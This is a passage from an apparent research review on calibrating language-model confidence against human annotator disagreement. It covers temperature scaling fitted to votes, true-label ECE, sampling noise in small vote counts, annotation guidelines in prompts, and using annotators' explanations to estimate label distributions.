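where *y*ᵢ is the majority label of item *i* and *p*ₜ is the model's probability after scaling. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, explain why this gives a temperature that is too low for items on which people disagree.

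Consider an item split 70/30, on which the model gives the majority label 0.9. Its loss is −log 0.9, and the loss keeps falling as the probability approaches 1, so the item pulls *T* down. Suppose the loss counts both labels in proportion to their votes instead. For a probability *p* on the majority label, it becomes

$$-0.7 \log p - 0.3 \log (1-p)$$

which is lowest at *p* = 0.7. The same item now pulls *T* up, and would settle at about 2.6 if it were the only one. Items that the model gets wrong pull *T* up under both procedures, so majority labels don't always produce a temperature below 1. They produce a lower one than the votes would, as long as the model is already more confident than the annotators are united. On a set of ambiguous photographs, for example, majority labels gave 2.03 and votes gave 3.18.

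Tao and colleagues measure the effect with a metric they call true-label ECE. They draw one label at random from the annotators' votes on each item, compute the ECE against the drawn labels, and average the result over 100 rounds. "True" means only that the label came from an actual person. If many items were split 70/30, a predictor with 0.7 confidence in the majority label would score close to 0, and one with 1.0 confidence would score about 0.3.

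Their illustration uses artificial points in three clusters. Points in the two outer clusters have one clear label each. In the middle cluster, 70% of annotators would choose one label and 30% another, so every point gets the same majority label and the training data no longer shows the disagreement. They trained a small neural network on majority labels, then fitted a temperature to majority labels and got 0.62, which makes probabilities more extreme. ECE against the majority label fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, while true-label ECE rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. Two other common corrections, Platt scaling and histogram binning, gave a true-label ECE within 0.1 percentage points of that. Nearly all of the remaining error was in the middle cluster. The total is about what one would expect from a model that is certain of every answer. If the clusters are equally large, a third of the points have a gap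 of 0.3 between confidence and annotator agreement, which averages to 0.10 across all points.

The remedy is to fit the correction to the votes, which requires no retraining of the model. These are the true-label ECE values for RoBERTa-Large on ChaosNLI:

| Correction | Labels needed for fitting | True-label ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 27.79% |
| Temperature | Majority label | 10.55% |
| Dirichlet calibration | Majority label | 11.55% |
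| Temperature | All votes | 3.22% |
| Temperature | One random vote per item | 2.82% |
| Dirichlet calibration | All votes | 2.57% |
| Temperature, smoothed target | Majority label | 4.16% |

Dirichlet calibration can adjust each label separately and has 12 parameters for three labels, while temperature scaling has one. The extra flexibility made the result slightly worse with majority labels and better with annotators' votes. This is good evidence that the main problem was the calibration target, not the simplicity of the correction.

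The most useful result in practice is that one vote per item worked almost as well as all of them. In all eight combinations of dataset and model that Tao and colleagues tried, using one vote came within 0.6 percentage points of using every vote. A randomly drawn vote gives the same loss on average as the full distribution, and because there is only one number to estimate, the noise in single votes largely cancels out over more than 1,500 items. A project could therefore send each calibration item to one randomly chosen annotator. Many published datasets can't be used this way because their creators released only the majority labels.

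The smoothed target is meant for such datasets. If the model gives the majority label 80% on average, the method keeps 80% for that label and spreads the remaining 20% evenly over all the labels. This works to the extent that the model's average uncertainty resembles the annotators' disagreement. The two did not match for one model of skin lesions, and true-label ECE fell only from 17.04% to 15.49%, compared with 7.10% when Tao and colleagues fitted the temperature to votes. The skin lesion votes were themselves simulated from published rates of agreement between dermatologists. The method also applies the same smoothing to every item. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of cyberbullying, notes that label smoothing in general has this limitation, since a fixed share carries no information about how people divided over a particular comment.

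Like ordinary ECE, true-label ECE averages over groups of items, which can hide errors on individual items. Suppose half the items split 90/10 and half split 50/50, and a model names a leading label with 0.7 confidence on all of them. A random annotator agrees with the model 70% of the time, so its true-label ECE is close to zero, but on every item its confidence differs by 0.2 from the share of annotators who chose that label.

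Something like this seems to have happened on ChaosNLI. Tao and colleagues also report a version of the Brier score that sums the squared differences over all labels. Ordinary temperature scaling with majority labels lowered this score by 0.113 for RoBERTa-Large. Fitting the temperature to votes lowered it by only another 0.017, or another 0.027 with Dirichlet calibration, although true-label ECE had dropped by more than two thirds. So majority labels provided most of the improvement that a single temperature can make on individual items here, whereas they did harm in the artificial example. Similarly, in Kohli's experiment, scaling the version of DeBERTa trained on majority labels barely changed the correlation between its entropy and the annotators' (0.487 before, 0.491 after). A single temperature softens every prediction but doesn't help a model identify which items people disagree about,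 which is why other researchers retrain the model on the votes.

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026), a smaller study, found the same shortfall for all nine combinations of model and dataset. Fitting the temperature to majority labels instead of votes worsened the Brier score by 0.079 on average for language and 0.003 for images. In language, the temperature fitted to votes was 2.2 to 3.5 times as high as the one fitted to majority labels. Some of that gap may be due to Dogah fitting the two temperatures on different items. The models were also small, and on the MultiNLI pairs they matched the majority only 50–53% of the time.

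### How far a few votes can be trusted

DistCE on ChaosNLI compares a model's predictions with 100 votes per example, but most datasets have three to five. If annotators are a random sample, the share who choose a label matches the population's share on average, and *Judging with Confidence* notes that its variance is inversely proportional to the number of votes. The next three paragraphs use the binomial distribution to calculate how much error remains, so their figures are not experimental results.

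When the true split between two labels is 70/30, the share measured from five votes differs from the true share by 0.17 on average. The average error falls to 0.11 with ten votes, 0.08 with twenty and 0.04 with a hundred. A model that states the correct 0.7 would therefore still have an average DistCE of 0.17 against five votes. RoBERTa's DistCE of 0.26 on ChaosNLI is far above the noise in 100 votes, but the same figure on a five-vote dataset would be hard to interpret.

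Noise also changes which answer gets the best score. Suppose a model knows that the true share is 0.7. It could state that, or it could state 0.8:

| Stated share | Average absolute distance from five votes | Average squared distance from five votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.173 | 0.042 |
| 0.8 | 0.167 | 0.052 |

When the true share is 0.7 and each item has five votes, a stated share of 0.8 has a lower average absolute distance from the observed shares than 0.7 does. Absolute distance is lowest at the median of the observed shares, which is 0.8 because four or five of the five votes go to the majority label 53% of the time. Squared distance is lowest at the mean, which is the true share. The problem with absolute distance gets worse with fewer votes. With a single vote per item, a stated share of 1.0 has an average absolute distance of 0.30, compared with 0.42 for the true share of 0.7.

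A proper scoring rule is one under which forecasters get the best score on average by stating the probabilities they believe. Squared error and the logarithmic loss used to fit temperatures are both proper. Baan and colleagues describe DistCE as proper too. It is lowest at the true distribution when the comparison uses the population's exact shares, but the table shows that this fails for a sample of five votes. With 100 votes at 70/30 the median and the mean coincide, so their results on ChaosNLI are safe. On smaller datasets, squared error is the better choice, because sampling noise adds the same amount to every model's score on average. For a stated share *c*, a true share *p* and *m* votes, the expected squared distance is

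$$(c-p)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{m}$$

and only the first term depends on the model.

Some properties of the votes take more annotators to estimate than others. Kohli drew small samples from ChaosNLI's 100 votes per item and compared their entropy with that of the full set. The correlation was 0.44 for three votes, 0.74 for ten and 0.85 for twenty. Three votes are therefore a poor guide to which items people disagree about most. Training on three votes per item gave 81% of the improvement that 100 votes would give in overall match to the votes, but only 51% of the improvement in ranking items by disagreement. The ranking improvement levelled off somewhere between 20 and 50 votes. Kohli expects the exact numbers to differ for other tasks.

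### Three meanings for one number

Part of the dispute comes from how people define calibration. In their later paper on predictive probabilities, Baan and colleagues collect published definitions, many of which don't specify whether the probability is that the model's answer is right or that a person would choose that label.

Measuring confidence against the majority makes sense when only the majority label will be used. A platform that deletes a comment if most of its moderators call it toxic needs to know how likely that outcome is, and a narrow majority has the same effect as a unanimous one. It also makes sense when a question has a right answer and the minority is mistaken. If each of ten annotators is independently right 70% of the time, and the two labels are equally likely beforehand, a seven-to-three majority is about 97% likely to be correct, so confidence of 0.7 would be much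 too low. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, found this kind of underconfidence in practice. They treated vote shares as the probability that the majority label was correct, compared them with reference labels in 39 crowdsourced datasets, and got an average ECE of about 12%.

A seven-to-three vote over the parachute would look the same, even though neither reading is a mistake. Baan and colleagues' case against ECE therefore depends on why annotators disagree, which can't be determined from vote counts. The case is strong for ChaosNLI, where careful screening and a second group of annotators make error an unlikely explanation for most splits. It would be weak for a dataset like the one with the newspaper's preprint prices if most disagreements there came from labels that annotators later withdrew. In the later paper, Baan and colleagues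 note that some projects instruct annotators to apply one prescribed reading. Such a dataset by definition has no legitimate variation to preserve, so developers can safely train a model to match its labels with calibrated confidence.

The majority label also depends on who voted. With a true split of 70/30, five random annotators produce a majority for the more popular label only 84% of the time. In this case, the right confidence that the five-vote gold label will be the more popular one is 0.84, rather than 0.70 (the share of people who agree with it) or 1.

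Tao and colleagues defend the second meaning, the chance that a randomly chosen annotator agrees with the model. They argue that it reflects the overconfidence a user sees when comparing the model's answer with one person's judgment. Checking it takes only one vote per item, and it gives the same result as the majority when everyone agrees. But a confidence of 0.7 in entailment doesn't show whether the other annotators would choose neutral or contradiction, which makes a large difference to anyone acting on the answer. This definition also assumes a population to draw annotators from. Baan and colleagues concede that a single distribution for all annotators is a simplification. If everyone in one community finds a comment toxic and everyone in an equally large one finds it harmless, a confidence of 50% is correct for the combined group but wrong for each community.

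The third proposal is to keep a model's confidence in the majority label separate from its estimate of how annotators split. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) support this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* They found that models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers were worse at predicting disagreement where annotators were sharply divided, whereas Yoon and colleagues had found that reasoning models state better-calibrated confidence. Ni and colleagues see no contradiction because they consider the two abilities "orthogonal", or independent. In their example, again a six-to-four split, a model that names the majority label with 100% confidence has no calibration error but misses the disagreement.

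The example proves that a model can score perfectly on the first task and badly on the second. It doesn't prove that the two abilities are unrelated across models. Showing that would require measuring both on the same items, and the two studies used different tasks. The ChaosNLI results give that claim some support. Of the nine models Nie and colleagues tested, DistilBERT was the least accurate on the inference pairs but came closest to the votes by one of their two measures. However, this is probably because it was less confident in general, rather than because it understood disagreement better.

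If the abilities are separate, a single probability can't measure both. To estimate the risk of error on its own, Baan and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes, comparing several models trained on the same task, or measuring how far a new item is from the training data.

They acknowledge that such an estimate is hard to check, because it isn't obvious what counts as an error when the answer is a distribution. One option is to count a forecast as correct if it comes within 0.1 of the observed share, and ask the model how likely that is. But if the true share is 0.7, a forecast of exactly 0.7 would pass only about 67% of the time with five votes, compared with about 98% with a hundred, so on ordinary datasets this test would mostly measure luck.

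## Annotation guidelines in the prompt

Annotators' instructions partly determine whether their disagreement is information or error. A model that labels text without the annotation guidelines may be uncertain only because it lacks the rules for choosing among several reasonable readings. Putting the guidelines in the prompt is an easy remedy. Several studies show that this makes models more accurate, but there is much less evidence that it makes their uncertainty resemble people's.

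### Inviting judgment or removing it

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between descriptive and prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, annotators use their own judgment, so the labels record their different beliefs. In prescriptive annotation, they apply one belief set out in the guidelines, whether or not they share it. A researcher studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a social media company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive ones.

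To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues split 60 people into three groups of 20, gave each group different instructions, and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. Fleiss' κ, in the last column, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
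| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

People given the short definition disagreed as much as people asked about their feelings, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on. Only people given the detailed guidelines agreed more.

The same post can therefore call for different levels of confidence, depending on the instructions annotators had. If average agreement is the chance that two random annotators agree, and every post divides people in the same proportion, then 73.9% agreement corresponds to a split of about 85 to 15, and 93.7% to about 97 to 3. A model that gives its label a probability of 0.85 would match the split among annotators who answered from personal feeling, but would be underconfident for those who had the full guidelines.

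Even detailed guidelines have gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgment. Röttger and colleagues treat the remaining disagreement in a prescriptive project as a "call to action", because either the annotators misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. In a descriptive project, the same disagreement may be what the researcher wanted to measure. Anyone who compares a model with a set of annotators' votes needs to know which instructions the annotators received.

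### Six prompts for Croatian headlines

*LLMs for Targeted Sentiment in News Headlines* (Juroš, Majer and Šnajder, 2024) contains the most direct test of guidelines and uncertainty. The task is to decide whether a headline conveys a positive, neutral or negative attitude towards a particular person, place or organization. The main dataset, STONE, has 2,855 Croatian headlines. Six annotators labelled each headline using detailed prescriptive guidelines, but their agreement was only moderate (κ = 0.416).

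The guidelines contain rules that a reader might not guess. A headline about Elizabeth Holmes's prison sentence is negative towards Holmes, because it concerns her own actions. A headline about a deadly earthquake in Indonesia is neutral towards Indonesia, because the country only suffered the event. A headline quoting a politician who regrets supporting Joe Biden is negative towards Biden but neutral towards the politician.

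Juroš and colleagues wrote six increasingly detailed prompts. Level 1 names the task and the three labels, level 2 adds a definition, and level 3 adds concise guidelines. Level 4 has comprehensive instructions without examples, level 5 adds examples with short explanations, and level 6 gives the guidelines exactly as the annotators saw them.

They scored the labels with F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the correct labels it finds. GPT-4's F1 was 65.9 at level 1, 70.2 at level 4 and 68.2 at level 6. The definition at level 2 did not help (64.3), much as the short definition of hate speech had not helped people agree. Llama 3 and Gemma, two small open models, improved mainly when the prompt included examples. BERTić, a smaller model fine-tuned on 1,614 labelled headlines, scored 74.9, so it learned more about the project's conventions from the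 labels than GPT-4 did from the guidelines.

They then measured uncertainty in three ways: sampling six answers per headline, asking the model for a distribution of six annotators' labels, and asking for its confidence in each of the three labels from 0 to 100. In each case they took the label with the most support and calculated the ECE. The averages below, in percentage points, are calculated from their figures for six models.

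| | Level 1 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling, six models | 14.2 | 12.3 | 12.0 | 11.6 |
| Stated distribution, six models | 12.6 | 12.1 | 9.7 | 11.4 |
| Stated confidence, six models | 22.5 | 21.6 | 20.7 | 20.6 |
| Repeated sampling, GPT-4 | 11.1 | 10.4 | 10.8 | 10.5 |
| Stated distribution, GPT-4 | 8.5 | 9.7 | 9.5 | 10.6 |
| Stated confidence, GPT-4 | 10.1 | 9.4 | 11.1 | 10.7 |

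On average, calibration improved with more detail. The best level was 6 for repeated sampling and stated confidence, and 5 for stated distributions. (The sampling figures for Gemma and Phi-3 are identical at every level, which may be a copying error.) But the gains varied widely between models. Gemma's error for stated distributions fell from 20.5 to 11.0 between levels 1 and 5, and Phi-3's from 18.5 to 9.6. The other four models got slightly worse on average, so these two account for the whole improvement at level 5. GPT-4, the most accurate model, gained little or nothing, and two of its three errors were higher at level 6 than at level 1.

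These mixed results don't show how well the models captured disagreement, because Juroš and colleagues scored calibration against the majority label. That scoring penalizes even an exact forecast of a divided vote. GPT-4's error for stated distributions rose from 8.5 to 10.6, but its forecasts of the votes could have either worsened or improved.

They also compared the size of the annotators' majority with that of the model's. F1 was highest when the annotators and the model were both unanimous and generally lowest when either was divided, so the models' votes carried some information about difficulty. They concluded that sampling reproduces label distributions more reliably than stated distributions do, though later studies dispute this. The comparison doesn't measure the distance between the two distributions or show whether the guidelines brought them closer.

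The experiment on prompt detail covers one dataset in one language. The models are also old, with a GPT-4 version from November 2023 and open models of at most nine billion parameters.

### What newer models gain from old guidelines

More recent work has used stronger models but has mostly measured accuracy. In *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the annotation guidelines for a corpus of medical abstracts in which experts had marked disease names. An answer counted as correct only if it had exactly the right words and the right category. F1 was 0.36 with a simple prompt and 0.46 with the guidelines. It rose to 0.50 after a model revised the guidelines based on GPT-4o's errors on a few abstracts, and to 0.58 when a human expert made the revisions.

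Many of the errors came from conventions that medical knowledge doesn't reveal. For example, the corpus counts "tumor" as a disease because its underlying vocabulary lists "tumor" and "cancer" as synonyms. GPT-4o often left the word unmarked, which is defensible because a tumor is a physical mass and could count as a symptom.

A follow-up by Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek on three biomedical datasets. On the disease dataset, the original guidelines raised GPT-5's F1 from 0.46 to 0.73. On a dataset of chemicals and diseases, where GPT-5 already scored 0.80 without guidelines, they raised its F1 by only 0.05. Guidelines seem to help most where a project's conventions differ from what the model would do without them.

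Refining the guidelines helped much less. In each round, a model looked for the most common type of error in ten abstracts and added a rule to the guidelines to prevent it. This typically raised F1 on 100 other abstracts by 0.01 to 0.03. The gains were statistically significant on all three datasets for Gemini but on none for DeepSeek. New rules fixed the errors they targeted but sometimes caused others, such as marking a general term as a disease. Both biomedical studies compared the models' annotations with a single gold annotation and did not ask the models for their confidence, so neither provides evidence about uncertainty.

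*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) instead compares 64 prompts by how often a model's label matched those of three human coders. Explicit classification rules were associated with the largest gain in agreement, about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for assigning the model a role. This measure uses every coder's label, but a model can still maximize it by always giving the majority label with complete certainty.

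### Disagreement that good guidelines leave behind

A better test would use items on which people still disagree after reading detailed guidelines. Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a collection, called ANT-A, in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* It has seven datasets of 1,500 texts or images, with five labels per item from a pool of ten professional annotators. The guidelines average about 3,900 to 27,500 characters, depending on the dataset. Before the main labelling, all ten annotators labelled about 50 items per dataset and asked questions, which the researchers answered by revising the guidelines.

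Annotators still disagreed, much more on some tasks than on others. At least four of the five annotators chose the same label for 89.9% of items in a task that matched images to text, but for only 44.8% in a task that classified social media text.

One task was to sort payments into 31 spending categories. For a payment to "Leisure Tea House", three annotators chose food and dining and two chose culture and leisure. The guidelines support both choices, because they put beverages under food and dining but put leisure venues, such as bars and card rooms, under culture and leisure. Ke and colleagues argue that such splits reflect real difficulty, since they had already clarified the rules. But adding one sentence about tea houses would probably settle this case. Guidelines can't anticipate every case, so new items will keep exposing gaps.

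The tea house also shows how a guideline could help a model be uncertain for the right reason. A model given both definitions could detect that they overlap, report a divided vote, and name the two rules as the cause.

The published scores don't reward this. One counts an answer as correct if at least two of the five annotators gave it, so a model can name either category for the tea house with complete certainty and get full credit. The other adds the model as a sixth annotator and recalculates Fleiss' κ. This measures agreement, although Ke and colleagues describe it as a comparison with the human label distribution. With a three-to-two split, 4 of the 10 pairs of annotators agree, or 40%. Adding the model raises this to 7 of 15 pairs (47%) if it picks the majority label, but leaves it at 40% (6 of 15) if it picks the minority label. The score therefore favours a model that always picks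 the majority label, and it can exceed the figure for people alone.

Ke and colleagues built an annotation system called ANT-OR, in which three copies of a model label each item and give reasons, and a fourth chooses the best-argued answer. When the system makes an error on one of 200 training items, a model compares that item with two similar ones the system got right and writes a rule to tell them apart. Under one such rule, a shop's name takes priority over the word "transfer" in the description of a payment. On the spending task, agreement (κ) was 0.838 with ANT-OR as an extra annotator and 0.835 for people alone.

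On average across the seven datasets, 74.7% of ANT-OR's answers matched an answer given by at least two annotators, compared with 59.9% for a single model with a plain prompt and 88.9% for people. On the most contested items, ANT-OR beat the same group of models without the learned rules by nearly eight percentage points. This is good evidence that more specific rules lead models to defensible answers. Neither score tests uncertainty, although ANT-A's votes could be used to do so.

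### Using disagreement to repair the guidelines

Disagreement can also show where guidelines need work. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators in ordinary projects do not record which guideline they relied on for each item, and proposes that they do. For the tea house, this would probably have shown three annotators citing the rule on beverages and two citing the rule on leisure venues. Researchers could then trace the disagreement to those rules and check a model's explanation of it against the rules the annotators cited.

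Models can search for such gaps on a larger scale. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) worked with a codebook, or set of annotation guidelines, that defines 29 things a mathematics tutor might do. Six models from different companies used an early version to label 6,595 remarks by tutors. The researchers measured disagreement on each remark as the entropy of the models' votes divided by its maximum. The result is 0 when all six agree, about 0.39 when they split three to three, and 1 when each chooses a different label.

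Two experts then gave feedback on labels or remarks selected with the help of these scores, and a model used the feedback to revise the codebook. He and colleagues tested each version by having the six models label 4,032 other remarks whose labels the experts had agreed on.

| Codebook | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model without expert input | 53.1% |
| Model's revisions, checked by experts (best variant) | 53.7% |
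| Revised from experts' answers to questions (best variant) | 60.5% |
| Revised from experts' labels and reasons for disputed remarks | 64.9% |
| Experts' own version after six months | 57.8% |

The models' disagreement helped identify difficult labels. With the early codebook, F1 was 0.295 for the ten labels with the most disagreement and 0.660 for the ten with the least. But the models could not resolve the difficult cases by themselves, because the data did not show how the experts wanted borderline remarks to be labeled. The experts provided this information through labels and reasons, which took each of them under three hours.

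However, those hours do not replace six months of work. The two experts gave this feedback after finishing the original project, so they already knew the difficult cases well. They had also produced the test labels. The experiment covers only one project, and it measures accuracy. Because the experts discussed each remark until they agreed, the test labels no longer contain the disagreement needed to test uncertainty.

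Researchers have applied the same idea to developers' specifications for how their models should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports that frequent violations of OpenAI's specification were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios on which models disagreed strongly, and that many of these scenarios revealed conflicts between the specification's principles. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a process for rewriting ambiguous rules so that models apply them more consistently. Both papers study agreement between models, which doesn't measure uncertainty about how people would interpret a rule, since six models may all read a rewritten rule the same way while human readers still disagree about it.

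### When the instructions change for people too

If a model uses guidelines as annotators do, changing the instructions should shift its answers in the same direction as theirs. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (2025), Li, Papay and Klinger gave people and five open models the same variations in wording. They collected 100 answers per item from each model and ten per item from people, then measured how far each change moved the distribution of labels. Their experiment comes closer to measuring uncertainty than anything in the biomedical studies, although it doesn't measure calibration.

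Replacing the labels with alternatives had the largest effect on the models, and adding definitions had a moderate one. Typing errors and reversed label order affected people less than models. Adding a definition of the task had no statistically significant effect on people rating emotions, which fits the weak effect of short definitions on hate speech labels. However, a modest shift is easy to miss with ten answers per item.

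The models' distributions were generally closer to people's when both received the same wording. This supports giving a model the annotators' actual instructions instead of a paraphrase. But most of the wording changes were small edits to a one-sentence question, so the result may not extend to long guidelines.

Changing the task design can even shift people's and models' labels in opposite directions. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) compares how task design affects the share of tweets that people and models label as offensive or as hate speech. Across designs, the share labelled offensive varied 1.4 times as much for models as for people, and the share labelled hate speech varied 1.9 times as much, although the two groups' designs were not identical. Asking about both categories together lowered people's share of offensive labels by about 6 percentage points but raised the models'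 share by nearly 3. Asking for a confidence score also shifted models' labels in different directions. A researcher who adds guidelines and a request for confidence at the same time therefore can't attribute the change in answers to the guidelines alone.

### Does better accuracy bring better uncertainty?

Guidelines that improve a model's accuracy often improve its measured calibration too, but this can happen without the model getting any better at predicting where annotators disagree.

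Suppose annotators choose between two labels for ten items, agreeing completely on eight and splitting 60/40 on the other two. A model always gives its answer a probability of 1. It mislabels three of the eight unanimous items when the prompt has no guidelines, but gives the majority label on all ten when guidelines are included.

| | Without guidelines | With guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that match the majority label | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
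| ECE against the majority label | 0.30 | 0 |
| Average total variation distance from the votes | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| The same distance on the two contested items | 0.40 | 0.40 |

ECE falls to zero, and the average distance from the votes falls by almost four fifths. Yet the model's stated certainty is unchanged on every item, and it is still just as wrong about the two items that divide people. Comparing a model with the full vote distribution is therefore not enough to rule out this explanation. The improvement that Juroš and colleagues found in weaker models could have happened this way, since those models also became more accurate.

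Guidelines could also make a model's uncertainty estimates worse. A model can process 27,500 characters of rules at once and apply them consistently, while people forget some rules and interpret others differently. If the model forecasts votes as though everyone reads a guideline the same way, as reasoning models tend to, it will overestimate agreement. Its forecasts could then become overconfident even if its labels become more accurate.

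An experiment to separate accuracy from uncertainty needs the same items labelled under different instructions. The data from Röttger and colleagues suit this well because three groups labelled the same 200 posts, and the labels and full guidelines are public. A researcher could give a model each set of instructions, always ask what share of annotators would call the post hateful, and compare every forecast with the votes of all three groups.

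If the model uses guidelines as people do, its forecasts should barely change when the short definition replaces the question about personal feelings. They should become much more certain with the full guidelines, and each forecast should best match the group that had the same instructions. A model that simply becomes more certain when the prompt is longer would fail the first of these tests, because the short definition would also make it more certain. Another check would be to add guidelines of similar length from an unrelated task. The researcher should also report the scores for posts on which the model's top label matched the majority under every prompt, so that gains in accuracy don't affect the result.

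Twenty votes per group are enough for a useful first test, but the posts and labels have been public for years, so newer models may have seen them in training. Because people with the full guidelines agreed so often, there are also few posts for testing whether a model can recognize the remaining disagreement. ANT-A has many more contested items, but only five votes on each and only one set of instructions. Collecting new labels for those items under two or three sets of instructions, with at least 20 annotators for each set, would give a much clearer answer.

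## Explanations from a few annotators

Collecting 100 votes on every item is expensive, and the votes alone don't show why people disagreed. A cheaper approach is to ask a few annotators to explain their labels, give the explanations to a language model, and have it estimate how a larger group would vote.

Explanations might bring a model's label distribution closer to people's votes, sound plausible, or give the reasons people actually had for disagreeing. The evidence for these three claims differs. Explanations do improve label distributions, although part of the gain probably comes from the labels that accompany them. Only small checks have tested plausibility, and the evidence on people's actual reasons comes almost entirely from explanations that people wrote.

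### Four explanations against a hundred votes

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Seeing the Big through the Small*, using VariErr NLI, the collection that contains the pair about newspaper preprints. Its 500 items come from ChaosNLI, so each has 100 votes from crowd workers. Each also has labels and explanations from four annotators, who could choose and explain more than one label per item. According to Weber-Genzel and colleagues, the four were master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers.

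Chen and colleagues used the 341 items with exactly four explanations. They ignored the later round in which annotators judged the explanations, so the prompts include some that their own writers rejected, such as the one for entailment in the newspaper pair.

They wrote three prompts, each of which gives the premise and hypothesis and asks the model to choose A, B or C. The basic prompt contains only this. Another adds the four explanations as "comments", without the labels. The most detailed prompt also ends each comment with the annotator's choice, as in "so I choose neutral", because the models sometimes took phrases such as "do not mention" as support for contradiction.

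In one item, the premise is an announcement of a new name for Krugman's column, and the hypothesis is that Krugman writes novels. Two explanations support contradiction, on the grounds that Krugman is a columnist. The other two support neutral, because the premise does not rule out that he writes other things too.

To get a distribution, Chen and colleagues took the model's raw scores for the letters A, B and C as the first token of its answer. They converted the scores with

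$$p_j = \frac{\exp(s_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k/\tau)}$$

where *s*ⱼ is the score for letter *j* and τ is a temperature, which they set to 20. Without explanations, an open model called Mixtral gave the Krugman pair scores of 5.9 for entailment, 6.3 for neutral and 43.3 for contradiction. At the ordinary temperature of 1, contradiction would get a probability of almost exactly 1. At 20 it gets 0.76, and the other labels get 0.12 each. The distributions in this experiment are therefore heavily softened, and someone who sampled Mixtral's answers in the usual way would see far less variation.

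Models also tend to favour certain letters, such as A, whichever label the letter stands for. Chen and colleagues therefore ran all six assignments of labels to letters and averaged the results. They presented the four explanations either together in one prompt ("serial" mode) or one per prompt, averaging the four outputs ("parallel" mode). Serial mode requires all 24 orders of the explanations, so it needs 144 prompts per item, compared with 24 in parallel mode.

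The order of the explanations matters. When the two explanations for contradiction came first, Mixtral gave the Krugman pair 0.50 for neutral and 0.34 for contradiction. With the order reversed, it gave 0.45 and 0.41.

These are the average total variation distances from the 100 votes, for Mixtral and for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3:

| Added to the prompt | Mixtral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
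| Nothing | 0.342 | 0.260 |
| Explanations, serial | 0.296 | 0.258 |
| Explanations, parallel | 0.290 | 0.260 |
| Explanations and labels, serial | 0.269 | 0.245 |
| Explanations and labels, parallel | 0.232 | 0.254 |

A uniform distribution, with one third on each label, has a distance of 0.350. Without explanations, Mixtral was barely better than that, so it had a lot of room to improve. Llama 3 started closer to the 100 votes than the four annotators' own labels were (0.296), and its best setting in the table lowered the distance by only 0.015.

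### What the labels contribute

Mixtral's best result came from a prompt with both labels and explanations. No prompt contained labels alone, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from each. Parallel mode also resembles counting votes, because each prompt pushes the model towards one annotator's label and the average combines all four.

Softening a vote count, by moving its shares towards uniform, can make it more accurate without a language model. Suppose a large population splits 68/25/7 on an item, which is 0.35 from uniform, the same distance as the average item here. The shares in four random votes would work out to be 0.23 from the true ones on average. Moving each share a quarter of the way towards one third reduces this to 0.17. That improvement of 0.06 is about as large as the one from the four annotators' labels (0.296) to Mixtral's best result (0.232).

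The prompts without labels provide cleaner evidence. Explanations alone lowered Mixtral's distance from 0.342 to 0.290, or to 0.262 when Chen and colleagues presented them as Mixtral's own earlier reply. But an explanation such as "not clear whether they write novels" nearly states the label, so even a prompt without labels contains much of the information in the votes.

### Why similar distances gave different training results

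Chen and colleagues also used the models' distributions as training data. They further trained two small text models, BERT and RoBERTa, which had already been trained on the inference task, on the 341 items. They then tested them on other ChaosNLI items. The table shows RoBERTa's F1 on the test set when the explanations were presented in parallel.

| Source of the training distributions | Distance from 100 votes | Distance correlation | F1 after training |
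|---|---|---|---|
| 100 votes | 0 | 1 | 0.650 |
| Four annotators' labels | 0.296 | 0.688 | 0.589 |
| Mixtral, nothing added | 0.342 | 0.593 | 0.472 |
| Mixtral, explanations and labels | 0.232 | 0.709 | 0.576 |
| Llama 3, nothing added | 0.260 | 0.677 | 0.535 |
| Llama 3, explanations | 0.260 | 0.812 | 0.611 |
| Llama 3, explanations and labels | 0.254 | 0.802 | 0.621 |

Mixtral's best distributions were closer to the votes than Llama 3's, but they produced a worse classifier. This is probably because average distance treats each item separately. Suppose people split 90/10 on one item and 70/30 on another. A model that predicts 80/20 for both is off by 0.1 on each, and so is a model that predicts 80/20 and 60/40. Only the second model's predictions show that people disagree more about the second item, which a classifier needs to learn.

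Distance correlation measures this kind of information. It takes the distance between every pair of items within each set of distributions, then checks whether pairs that are far apart in one set are also far apart in the other. Shrinking every distribution towards the centre by the same factor doesn't lower a model's score. Llama 3's output looked much like a copy of the human votes shrunk in this way.

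The comparison also shows that explanations without labels helped Llama 3 place the items relative to one another. They raised its distance correlation from 0.677 to 0.812 and the classifier's F1 from 0.535 to 0.611. Its average distance stayed at 0.260 and so did not reflect this improvement.

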